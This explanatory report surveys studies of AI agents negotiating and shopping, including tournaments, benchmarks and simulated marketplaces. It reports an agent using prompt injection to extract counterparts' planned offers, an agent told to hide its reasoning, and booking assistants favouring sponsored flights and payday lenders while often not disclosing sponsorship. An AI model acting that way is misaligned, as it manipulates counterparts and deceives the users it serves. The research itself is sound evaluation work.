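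The furniture tasks involved only a price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The contracts covered several issues that mattered more to one side than to the other. For example, a tenant who cares most about the moving date might accept a higher rent to get the date they want, and both sides could end up better off than if they had met halfway on every issue.

The organisers scored agents on four measures. Value claimed was what an agent gained for itself. In the furniture tasks, this was how much better its deal was than a stated alternative, such as selling the chair to a used-furniture store, and an agent that made no deal scored zero. In the contract tasks, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points and got 500 if it made no deal. Value created was the sum of both sides' points. Subjective value was the counterpart's opinion of the negotiation, including whether it had been fair. Efficiency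 was the number of messages, with fewer being better.

The counterparts giving those opinions were also language models. To check whether their ratings resembled human ones, the researchers had a model read transcripts of negotiations involving people and predict how each person had rated the experience. The predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the real ratings. This is useful evidence, but a model could still rate many things more favorably than a person would.

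Instructions made a large difference. In the chair task, the same model gained an average of $9.80 per negotiation under the least successful prompt and $49.13 under the most successful. The agents also reached agreement much less often than Liang and Xu's did, closing only 68% of chair negotiations, 69% of employment contracts and 63% of rentals. The model alone can't explain this, because Liang and Xu's totals imply that GPT-4o-mini closed at least 90% of its supply contracts. Some participants wrote prompts that drove counterparts away, but the tasks also differed. Agents in the chair task had an alternative if they walked away, whereas those negotiating the supply contract got nothing.

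### Warmth, dominance and lost deals

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant instructing the agent to be friendly and understand the other side's needs, while dominance meant instructing it to be firm and press its own interests. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

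Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals, created more value and left counterparts more satisfied. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, but their talks ran longer, and longer talks were more likely to fail. For example, an agent that gains $60 from each sale but closes only 40% of its negotiations would average $24 per negotiation, while one that gains $40 and closes 80% would average $32. Averaging gains over completed deals only would rank the first agent higher.

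MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one entry, an agent called The Art of the Deal, that was told to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. So many counterparts walked away that it struggled to claim value. Another entry, Therapist 2.0, was told to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get every drop of value from the deal. It did well at both building rapport and claiming value. Warmth helped here by keeping the other side talking, but Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, said it may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will put up with rudeness.

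These results don't prove that adding warm words to a prompt will improve it, because participants chose their own wording and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. A firmer test would add or remove warmth from the same instructions and compare the results. Other evidence is mixed. When Liang and Xu removed messages and let agents exchange only numbers, agreement fell slightly, from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the differences between companies remained. Project Deal found no clear effect from telling agents to bargain aggressively.

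Some of the best entries used tactics that would make little sense against a person. The overall winner, NegoMate, had its model reason step by step before bargaining, setting out its goals, the importance of each issue and when it would walk away. Negotiation teachers have recommended this preparation for decades, but few people would do it thoroughly nearly 400 times in a row. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a successful agent of this kind whose prompt also told it to hide its reasoning from counterparts.

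Another agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection to make counterparts reveal the offers they were planning, then pressed them towards the best one. It was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which lowered its overall result because the organisers had chosen to count satisfaction.

### Why a tournament rank depends on the field

Every agent met every other agent in both roles, so none could win by facing weaker opponents. The researchers also found that rankings settled after about 200 negotiations, so chance played a small part. But neither safeguard shows how the agents would rank against a different set of opponents.

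A tough agent might gain $60 from each pushover and never reach a deal with a firm opponent, while a moderate agent gains $40 from each pushover and $30 from each firm opponent. If 90% of the field are pushovers, the tough agent ranks higher, averaging $54 to the moderate agent's $39. If only half are, the moderate agent ranks higher, averaging $35 to the tough agent's $30, even though neither agent has changed how it bargains.

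Among the 157 people who entered both rounds of the competition, prompts became less warm and more dominant after participants saw their first results. An agent that did well against the preliminary entries would have faced tougher opponents in the final. It would face different opponents again in a real market, where some are people and the rest run on many different models.

How much an agent's susceptibility to manipulation affects its rank also depends on how often opponents exploit it, just as the obedient cartridge buyer's average loss depended on the number of doctored listings. If only one of the 197 finalists had used prompt injection, each of the others would have faced that agent in only 2 of 392 negotiations per task.

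### AgoraBench: nine fixed markets

Fixed scenarios avoid some of this by giving every model the same situation. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgoraBench, a benchmark with nine such scenarios. Five involve a single product: a plain market, a market where either party may misrepresent the goods, a monopoly, a market that allows payment by instalments, and a market where the seller has a bad reputation. The other four repeat the last four of these with several products, so the buyer can settle for something other than its first choice. The seller always begins by asking more than the buyer is willing to pay.

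Oh and colleagues score the buyer with a formula called MERIT:

MERIT = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × price movement + 1.10 × product match

The surplus share is the buyer's part of the gap between the most it would pay and the seller's cost. Price movement is how far the price fell from the seller's first asking price towards that cost. Product match measures how similar the purchase is to what the buyer wanted, based on the meaning of their text descriptions. Suppose a camera costs the seller $400, the seller asks $550, and the buyer would pay up to $500. Buying it for $450 scores about 2.2 out of 3.

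The researchers chose the weights by asking 180 people which of two negotiations was better and fitting the formula to their answers. MERIT predicted these preferences better than profit alone, scoring 0.80 against 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People evidently care about getting the right product as well as a low price. But the formula can score a bad deal too highly. If the buyer pays $520 for the camera, $20 over its limit, the surplus share is zero, yet the purchase still scores about 1.28, mostly because it is the right camera. Its surplus score in TERMS-Bench would be negative.

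A false description can leave the score unchanged. If the seller passes off a faulty camera as sound, the formula still uses the same buyer's limit, price and product name. This may be one reason four of the five models tested scored higher in the deceptive single-product market than in the plain one. Another may be that the markets use different products. The monopoly, instalment and bad-reputation markets all allow deception too, so AgoraBench cannot isolate the effect of, say, a monopoly among honest traders.

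Its simpler experiments are easier to interpret. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the buyer, cutting the seller's opening price for a camera from $550 to $520 lowered the average sale price from $445 to $432. Letting the buyer make the first offer brought it down to $423, but Gemini 1.5 Flash gained nothing from going first and paid $486. In another conversation, GPT-4o-mini as the buyer offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and finally agreed to $480, which few human buyers would do.

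Oh and colleagues then used MERIT to improve the agents, both by putting feedback in their prompts and by fine-tuning them (training them further) on the human preferences. They report that both methods raised deal rates across several models. This gain is useful if the extra deals fall within both sides' limits. It would not show that an agent learned to spot a misdescribed camera, because the score it learned from doesn't account for misdescribed goods.

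Researchers can also use fixed scenarios to compare agents with people, though the results vary. In PieArena, the benchmark based on business-school exercises, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed students who had taken a semester of negotiation training. But *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four models with human negotiators, found that the people adapted to their position and their opponent, while the models tended to fix on an extreme price whatever their bargaining power. More capable models did not perform better. In Liang and Xu's study, stronger models did create more value, but mostly by choosing better order sizes, a skill that bargaining over price alone doesn't test.

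## Choosing a product from a page of listings

Most online shops set fixed prices, so the agent's main decision is which listing to buy. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tests this decision with ACES, the Agentic e-Commerce Simulator, which was first released in August 2025. The October 2025 version covers seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with the most detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three.

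### A shop with eight listings

The mock shop stocks eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, with eight real Amazon listings for each. The agent opens the shop in a browser, gets a screenshot of the eight listings for one kind of product in two rows of four, and adds one to the cart. There are no product pages, so the screenshot shows everything the agent needs to choose.

The standard ACES prompt asks for a good product for a typical person and gives no other requirements. Most choices therefore have no single right answer, since a cheap stapler and a sturdy one could both qualify. ACES can show what makes an agent switch from one to the other, but usually not whether the switch left the buyer worse off.

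### Missed bargains

Some of the tests have a correct answer. In one group, the prompt asks for a product that only one listing matches, such as a fitness watch for no more than $25, a pink stapler or Colgate toothpaste. The newer models rarely failed these tests. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the wrong colour 3.8% of the time.

In another group, the eight listings are identical except that one is slightly cheaper or has a slightly higher customer rating. The prompt doesn't mention price or ratings, but a sensible buyer has no reason to choose any other listing. These are the shares of trials in which each model did so anyway:

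| Model | Missed a 1% discount | Missed a 10% discount | Missed a rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An agent that picked at random would fail 87.5% of the time, so GPT-4o did only a little better than chance at picking the better-rated product. Newer models usually did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better-rated product about four times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7.

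These rates treat all mistakes equally, regardless of how much money each one loses. GPT-4o missed the 1% discount far more often than the 10% discount, but missing the larger discount cost more. Averaged over all trials, it overpaid by about 0.26% of the regular price in the test with the 1% discount and 0.68% in the test with the 10% discount. In another test, the researchers gave all eight listings slightly different prices, with a standard deviation of 30 cents. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to find the cheapest in 8.3% of those trials, but the second-cheapest listing costs only about 17 cents more on average. Testers who want to know a buyer's baseline loss should therefore report the money lost as well as the number of mistakes.

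Allouah and colleagues also read the explanations agents gave for their failures. Some agents treated all the listings as identical. Others noticed the best listing but bought another, either giving no reason or saying that they preferred the "standard" price. A 1% discount is too small to justify distrusting a product, though a person might distrust one that costs far less than identical products.

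### Turning choices into odds

Real listings differ in several ways at once, so the researchers also measured how agents weigh one attribute against another. For each kind of product, they generated 500 versions of the page. In each version they shuffled the positions and randomly changed the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and placement of three tags: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement from the shop) and a warning that only a few items remained. Because listings in the top row were no better on average than those in the bottom row, if an agent bought more from the top row, the row's position must have been the cause.

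To separate the effects, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit, a standard economic model of how people choose among several options. It gives each listing a score:

score = position effect + tag effects + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

The model then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of choosing a listing = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all eight listings

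A higher score makes a purchase more likely but never certain. The researchers estimated the position effects, tag effects and values of a, b and c that best fit each agent's choices.

Each coefficient translates into a change in the odds of a listing being picked, meaning the chance that the agent picks it divided by the chance that it doesn't. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient for the top row is 1.224. Since exp(1.224) is about 3.4, moving a listing from the bottom row to the top row multiplies its odds by 3.4. If the agent picks a lamp in the bottom row 10% of the time, the odds are 1 to 9, and moving the lamp to the top row raises them to 3.4 to 9, a 27% chance.

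That calculation assumes the other seven listings stay in place. On a real page, a lamp that moves up usually pushes another one down. If two lamps in the same column swap rows, the odds of choosing the one that moved up over the one that moved down increase more than elevenfold (3.4 × 3.4).

### Position bias on a page and in a list

The published coefficients also show what would happen if all eight listings were identical. An agent with no position bias would choose each one 12.5% of the time. The three models would choose them at these rates:

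| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

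All three models favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. The top-left corner was by far the best position for a product when GPT-4.1 was shopping, but slightly worse than average when Claude Sonnet 4 was. If a shop charged sellers extra for that corner, the value of the placement would depend on which model its customers used.

Preferring the top row may be reasonable, because many shops put their most relevant products first, but it's hard to think of a good reason to prefer the second column to the first. This bias hardly harms a buyer when the agent is choosing among eight nearly identical staplers, but it does more harm when the agent passes over a clearly better product.

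The bias also appeared when the researchers replaced the screenshot with plain product data, so it doesn't come from how the models read images. A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, shows an example of this data. The first entry is a fluoride-free toothpaste at $35.97, rated 4.5 and tagged as sponsored. The eighth is a Colgate toothpaste at $12.96, rated 4.7 and tagged Overall Pick. With data in this form, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first entry and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Shops that send data straight to agents will therefore still have to decide whose product to list first.

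Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced their position bias. When the researchers also told them to put price first, the agents became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the Overall Pick tag, but some position bias remained. Allouah and colleagues conclude that fixing this probably requires changing the design of the system rather than the prompt. One option is for the buyer's software to shuffle the listings before the model reads them. The model would still favour certain positions in each purchase, but sellers could not pay to be in them.

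### Human shoppers and reasoning effort

Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models and switched off optional reasoning, arguing that shoppers won't wait for a slow agent. This may have made the agents look more biased than they need to be. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at different levels of reasoning effort and compared them with field data on human shoppers. They found that a product's position affected the final choice mainly when reasoning effort was low.

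They also studied how agents decide which listings to inspect, an earlier step that ACES leaves out. Agents searched more extensively than people. Both agents and people were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, but rank affected the agents less. The agents were also least likely to inspect listings in the middle, a pattern absent from the human data. This resembles language models' known tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long text. More reasoning effort reduced the pattern in every model that showed it.

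Which listings an agent opens can bias what it buys, even if it chooses fairly among the products it has opened. Suppose an agent opens the top listing in 90% of sessions and a middle listing in 60%, and buys each product in a fifth of the sessions where it opens the listing. It would buy the top product in 18% of sessions and the middle one in 12%. Better comparison of the opened products would not close that gap, because the agent never sees the middle product's details in 40% of sessions.

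Another comparison with people seems to show the opposite. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that order, price, rating and persuasive messages all shifted agents' choices much more than they shifted people's. They ran more than 80,000 shopping experiments with 17 models, using software that edits a web page before the agent sees it.

The two results can both be true, because Wadi and Ma found a smaller effect of rank on what agents inspect, while Cherep and colleagues measured what agents chose. Greater sensitivity also isn't always a fault. For example, an agent is right to always buy the cheaper of two identical products, even though this makes it as sensitive to price as it can be. The persuasive messages are better evidence of a weakness, because appeals to authority, popularity or scarcity changed the agents' choices even between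 otherwise identical products.

### What a badge or a higher rating is worth

Allouah and colleagues' coefficients also allow a comparison of the things that a seller or a shop can change. For a listing that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the chances become:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
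| Price cut of 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

For all three models, the shop's endorsement helped a product far more than a 10% discount did. The researchers calculate that a seller with an Overall Pick tag could charge 65% to 138% more, depending on the model, without losing sales. These large figures need some caution because the researchers kept their price changes small enough not to transform the market, and a doubled price is probably outside the range they tested.

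Trusting the endorsement may be reasonable. It was assigned at random in the experiment, but in a real shop it might reflect something the agent can't see, such as how many customers return the product. Because the agent can't check, its trust gives the shop a good deal of power over what the agent buys.

The sponsored tag lowered sales with all three models, but advertising to agents can still increase sales because sellers buy ads largely to get a better position. With Claude Sonnet 4, the tag multiplies a listing's odds of being chosen by about 0.87, and a move to the top row multiplies them by 3.4. Together, they nearly triple the odds.

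### New models, new bestsellers

Models also differed in which products they chose. When the researchers shuffled the unaltered listings 1,000 times, Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of the fitness-watch trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it in about 25%. The agents never bought some of the staplers, including the one from Amazon Basics. If most shoppers used the same few models, a seller could lose nearly all its customers without its product getting worse.

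A model update can also change which products an agent buys. Between the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash and its official release, sales moved substantially from some products to others, and the preference for the bottom row became a preference for the top row. A bias measured on one version may therefore not hold for the next. The broad pattern has lasted longer, as the poster by Besbes and colleagues on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview still reports position effects that differ by model, a penalty for sponsored tags and a large reward for endorsements.

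### Descriptions written for AI buyers

Sellers can respond to these preferences by rewriting their listings. To see how much they might gain, Allouah and colleagues randomly picked one product of each kind from those the agent sometimes bought. They showed a second model the page, the product's features and every competitor's market share, and asked it to rewrite the description to appeal to the buying agent. They didn't let the model invent features or add irrelevant keywords. They then compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it, using the same shuffled pages.

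On average, the rewritten product's market share rose by 2.69 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.64 with GPT-4.1 and 4.83 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the change was statistically significant in only six of the 24 combinations of product and buying agent. In those six, the gains ranged from 9 to 23.6 points, and the largest was for an iPhone cover sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of GPT-4.1's average gain came from a mousepad, which gained 21.8 points, and a lamp, which gained 16.3. Other combinations may have had smaller gains that went undetected, since 200 trials are too few to tell a rise of two or three points from chance.

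A seller who repeated the process, keeping whatever wording sold best, might do better than a single attempt suggests. But only one seller on each page rewrote its description. Market shares add up to 100%, so if all eight sellers did the same, many of the gains would cancel out. Besbes told Digital Commerce 360 (2025) that sellers may need to optimize listings for algorithmic buyers, and that platforms might make money from such adjustments.

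Rewriting a product description to attract buyers' AI agents can be marketing or manipulation, depending on what the rewrite changes. If the original description omitted that a lamp can be dimmed, adding that fact is ordinary marketing and helps the agent choose well. Claiming that a lamp can be dimmed when it can't is manipulation. A rewrite is harder to classify when it keeps the same facts but uses words that happen to make a particular model more likely to choose the product. Nothing in it is false, but it changes the agent's choice without giving it any new information.

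Such a change can still leave the buyer worse off. Suppose one lamp would give the buyer $12 of value above its price and another would give $8. If new wording shifts a fifth of purchases from the first lamp to the second, buyers lose an average of 80 cents of value per purchase. ACES cannot detect this loss because it does not assign the products a value to the buyer. A higher market share after rewriting shows that wording can influence an agent, but not that the agent made a worse choice.

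To find out, a tester could assign those values and test the agent with four descriptions of the same lamp: the original, one with a missing fact added, one with the same facts in different words, and one with a false claim. An agent that responds only to the added fact is reading the listing properly. If the reworded version changes the agent's choice, sellers can exploit that without lying, so a ban on false advertising would not fix the problem.

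### When the shop owns the agent

In ACES the agent works for the buyer, but many shopping assistants belong to a shop or a platform. MIT IDE's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* calls these "bowling-shoe" agents, because customers use them on the premises and don't own them. They are convenient, but the shop or platform has an incentive to design them to benefit itself or its sellers. A "bring-your-own" agent is one the customer brings to the shop or platform.

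*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton and the University of Washington, tested what happens when the two interests conflict. The researchers had 23 models act as a booking assistant on a travel site. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, told the assistant that the company earned commissions from certain airlines and encouraged it to favour their flights. When a user asked for a flight, the assistant had two to choose from, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much as the other.

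Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. In a variation where the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average.

This result seems to contradict ACES, where a sponsored tag made a purchase less likely, but the two tests used different kinds of sponsorship. In ACES it was a label on somebody else's page, while in the flight test it was a request from the company that ran the assistant. A model can discount an advertisement it reads on a page and still promote a product for its operator, so a test of the first tendency is weak evidence of the second.

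The test measures how an assistant treats the customer when serving the customer well would cost its operator money. Wu and colleagues deliberately made the operator's request a suggestion rather than an order, so an assistant could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying. An assistant that recommended the expensive flight had found both flights and understood the prices, so the recommendation was not a failure of competence.

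Assistants recommended the sponsored option 64.1% of the time to users whose messages suggested a well-paid job, compared with 48.6% for users who seemed poorer. With reasoning, the rate rose by 17.5 points for wealthier users and fell by 9 points for poorer users, though the drop was within the margin of error. So while reasoning effort seems to reduce position bias, it doesn't reliably make an assistant act more in the customer's interest.

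Telling the assistants to act only in the customer's interest didn't reliably stop them from recommending the sponsored flight. Most models recommended it less often, though many still did some of the time. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials.

In another experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. The right response was to book it, but every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. When the assistants mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out its price 21% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so a test that checks only for false statements would pass all of these replies.

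In the flight test, the advertising was part of the assistant's own advice, so these results don't describe how the largest chatbots carry ads now. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ads in ChatGPT appear below the response, for some users of the Free and Go plans, and that the platforms generally label sponsored material clearly.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two from OpenAI. The models recommended the sponsored flight between 17% (Phi-4-mini) and 81% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the time. GPT-4o's rate was 45%, lower than the roughly 71% that Maier and colleagues inferred from the original results, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

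The replication also shows how easily such a test can go wrong. Another language model judged which flight each reply had recommended. In the first attempt, Maier and colleagues set the judge's output limit so low that it used up the limit on reasoning and returned no answer. The software recorded every such case as unclear, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%. Anyone who saw only that figure would have concluded that the assistants almost always put their users' interests first.

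With the judge fixed, Maier and colleagues tested a defence in which the user asked the assistant for a neutral comparison table before it made a recommendation. This cut the sponsored rate from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open-weight models, and from 53% to zero across the two from OpenAI. The precaution takes little effort, but the test was an easy one for it, with only two flights and a large difference in price. The defence also relies on the assistant to put every option in the table.

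A comparison table would help a customer less if every sponsored option would hurt them. In a further experiment, the sponsors were payday lenders and the user said they were in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 95.8% of theirs. A table comparing payday loans would have shown that user which was cheapest, but the better advice may have been to take none of them.

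## Magentic Marketplace: searching, comparing and paying among many sellers

Magentic Marketplace, which Microsoft released in October 2025, is closer to a real market than the ACES shop, where an agent sees all eight listings at once and can't ask the sellers anything. Up to 100 customers' agents shop among up to 300 businesses, and each agent has to find suitable sellers, ask about missing details, compare offers and pay. Bansal and colleagues ran the market with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, all released in 2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the whole market with 2026 models, although newer tests cover parts of it.

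### How the market works

The agents interact through a central server, using five actions. A customer's agent can search for businesses and pay for an order. A business's agent can send an order proposal, which lists items, quantities and prices. Both can send text messages and fetch new ones. A customer's agent must specify a proposal when it pays, so it can buy only what a business has formally offered. Businesses' agents can't search for customers, so a customer's agent starts every sale.

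One simulated customer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent's search returns only names and short descriptions. One restaurant, Casa Sabor Mexicano, is described as lively and welcoming, but the description doesn't mention that it has live music and no parking. An agent has to ask about such amenities before it can tell whether a restaurant is suitable.

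The restaurants and customers are synthetic, as are the building contractors in a second version of the market. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities. For each customer, the researchers generated several businesses that sell the right items, drew their prices at random and gave only some of them the right amenities. They also made sure that no customer's order was contained in another's, so a business built for one customer rarely suits another. With 300 businesses and 100 customers, about three businesses sell every item a given customer wants, and not all of those businesses have the right amenities.

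### What an order is worth

Bansal and colleagues calculate the customer's gain from each order, which they call utility:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item the customer wants and the business has every required amenity, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average total price of the wanted items. If that average is $20, a fully met request is worth $40 to the customer, so a correct order at $18 yields $22. A $15 order from a restaurant that lacks the required outdoor seating yields minus $15, because fit is 0 and the customer still pays. Buying nothing yields zero. Consumer welfare is the sum of these amounts over all completed orders.

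This makes checking the requirements far more important than finding a low price. Paying $23 instead of $18 for a correct order costs the customer $5, while buying the $15 order leaves her $37 worse off than buying the correct one for $18. Real customers are usually more forgiving, since they would still get some value from tacos eaten indoors. WebShop would have given partial credit for such a purchase.

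Setting the value at twice the average price also affects every percentage the researchers report. If the value were $30 instead of $40, the correct order would yield only $12, but the wrong one would still lose $15. The same mistakes would then take away a larger share of the available welfare. The percentages are useful for comparing models within this market but don't measure how much a real shopper would lose.

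### Separating bad searches from bad decisions

To interpret the agents' scores, the researchers compared them with simple rules that use different amounts of information. Suppose three restaurants sell everything the customer wants. The first charges $15 but has no outdoor seating. The second charges $18 and the third $23, and both have all the amenities. The rules would give these results:

| Rule | Average utility |
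|---|---|
| Pick at random among restaurants with the right items | $8.00 |
| Pick the cheapest restaurant with the right items | −$15.00 |
| Pick at random among restaurants with the right items and amenities | $19.50 |
| Pick the cheapest restaurant with the right items and amenities (optimal) | $22.00 |

The cheapest restaurant happens to be the unsuitable one here, but over many customers, picking the cheapest should do a little better than picking at random, because it saves money and is no more likely to miss an amenity. An agent that beats both rules must have learned something about amenities, and one that also beats the third must have used prices too.

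The researchers then ran the agents with two kinds of search. In lexical search, the agent writes its own query and gets pages of ten businesses matched on menu items. In perfect search, the agent receives the three businesses that best match the request. Suppose the optimal result is $22, and an agent earns $21 with perfect search but $12 with lexical search. It loses $1 through its conversations and final choice, and another $9 because it has to find the businesses itself.

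With ordinary search, the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat the first two rules but generally not the third. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat all three and came very close to the optimum. In their blog post, Bansal and colleagues instead say that GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Claude Sonnet nearly reached the optimum, so the exact ranking at the top deserves little weight. In both accounts, good search results helped a great deal.

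Smaller open-weight models gave mixed results. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B outperformed the older GPT-4o in the restaurant market. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B was competitive when search was perfect, but did much worse when it had to pick suitable businesses from a list that included irrelevant ones. The larger Qwen3-14B did badly in both conditions.

However, perfect search both gives the agent the right businesses and limits the results to three. A model could do better because it no longer has to write a good query or because it has fewer distractions. In another experiment, the researchers varied the number of ordinary search results, which helps separate these explanations.

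### More search results, worse purchases

An agent can read 100 listings much faster than a person can, so a longer list might be expected to help it find a better deal. The researchers raised the limit on search results from 3 to 100, and consumer welfare fell for every model they tested. These are the approximate totals for the 100 restaurant customers, from the blog post, with the optimum at about 2,200:

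| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 2,000 | 1,100 | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | about 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 65.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | about 21% |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 4.3% |

The falls for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o come from the paper, and the other two are calculated from the rounded totals. The blog post's text gives GPT-5's welfare with 100 results as 1,400, but its chart shows about 1,100, which matches the 44% fall in the paper.

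The models ranked very differently when they received 100 search results instead of three. GPT-5 fell from first of five to fourth, and GPT-4o rose from last to second, although its own score hardly changed. A buyer who chooses a model from a test with short lists of results could therefore pick one that does badly in a marketplace with long ones.

GPT-5's result of 2,000 also helps to explain why perfect search improved outcomes. With only three ordinary results, GPT-5 came within about 10% of the optimum, so its queries must usually have brought suitable businesses to the top of the list. The longer list itself therefore seems to have caused its trouble with 100 results, since bad queries can't have been the main cause.

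Bansal and colleagues call this a paradox of choice, a term for people choosing worse, or not at all, when they have more options. The name is a little misleading here, because only about three businesses in the market sell what each customer wants, and most of the other 97 results are unsuitable. The agents failed to ignore many bad options, rather than being overwhelmed by 100 good ones. In a real city, a longer list might also contain a cheaper restaurant that meets every requirement, and an agent that filtered well could benefit from it. This market offers little such benefit, so it is a much better test of the harm from a long list than of the benefit.

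The agents that contacted more businesses didn't do better either. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business on the list, and its messages rose from about 5 per customer to more than 110, yet it lost about a fifth of its welfare. GPT-4.1 sent only 5 to 10 messages per customer throughout and lost much less welfare. Claude Sonnet 4 sent about 10 to 15, but often to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

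The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1 was better at guessing from a short description which businesses to contact. They also suggest that extra conversations could hurt because each one adds text the model has to keep track of, and because contacting more unsuitable businesses makes the first offers more likely to be bad. An agent inclined to take an early offer would then make a poor purchase. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis and note that their market design may have contributed.

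Agents contacting too few businesses can't fully explain the fall in welfare, although Gagan Bansal gave that simpler explanation in a later talk about Magentic Marketplace. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o contacted few businesses and lost the least welfare, while Gemini contacted them all and lost more.

A fall in total welfare also doesn't show what went wrong in individual purchases. Claude Sonnet 4's total works out at $18 per customer with three search results and $6 with 100. Suppose every correct order yields $22 and every wrong one loses $15, as in the earlier example. An average of $6 could mean that 43% of customers got a wrong order and the rest a correct one, or that 73% got nothing and the rest a correct order. A spending check before payment might prevent wrong orders, but it wouldn't help customers who got nothing. Testers should report how many orders were correct, wrong or missing alongside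 the total.

The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its 44% fall shouldn't be taken as the best the model could do. It might have handled 100 results better with more reasoning. In the study by Wadi and Ma, low reasoning effort also made position bias worse. Position bias is a different problem from list length, but in both cases an agent has to weigh material spread over a long page.

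### Taking the first offer

The best-known result from Magentic Marketplace is first-proposal bias, the tendency of agents to accept the first offer they receive. In this experiment, agents could receive three offers, so an agent with no preference for order would accept each one a third of the time. In the blog post's chart, GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B accepted the first offer every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 93.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7% and GPT-OSS-20B 80%. Among the models that reliably completed purchases, GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, accepting the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time in the contractor market.

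All these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on about 15 choices. A sample that small can show that a model is biased if it takes the first offer 14 times out of 15, but it can't show that a model at 60% is less biased than one at 80%, a difference of only three choices.

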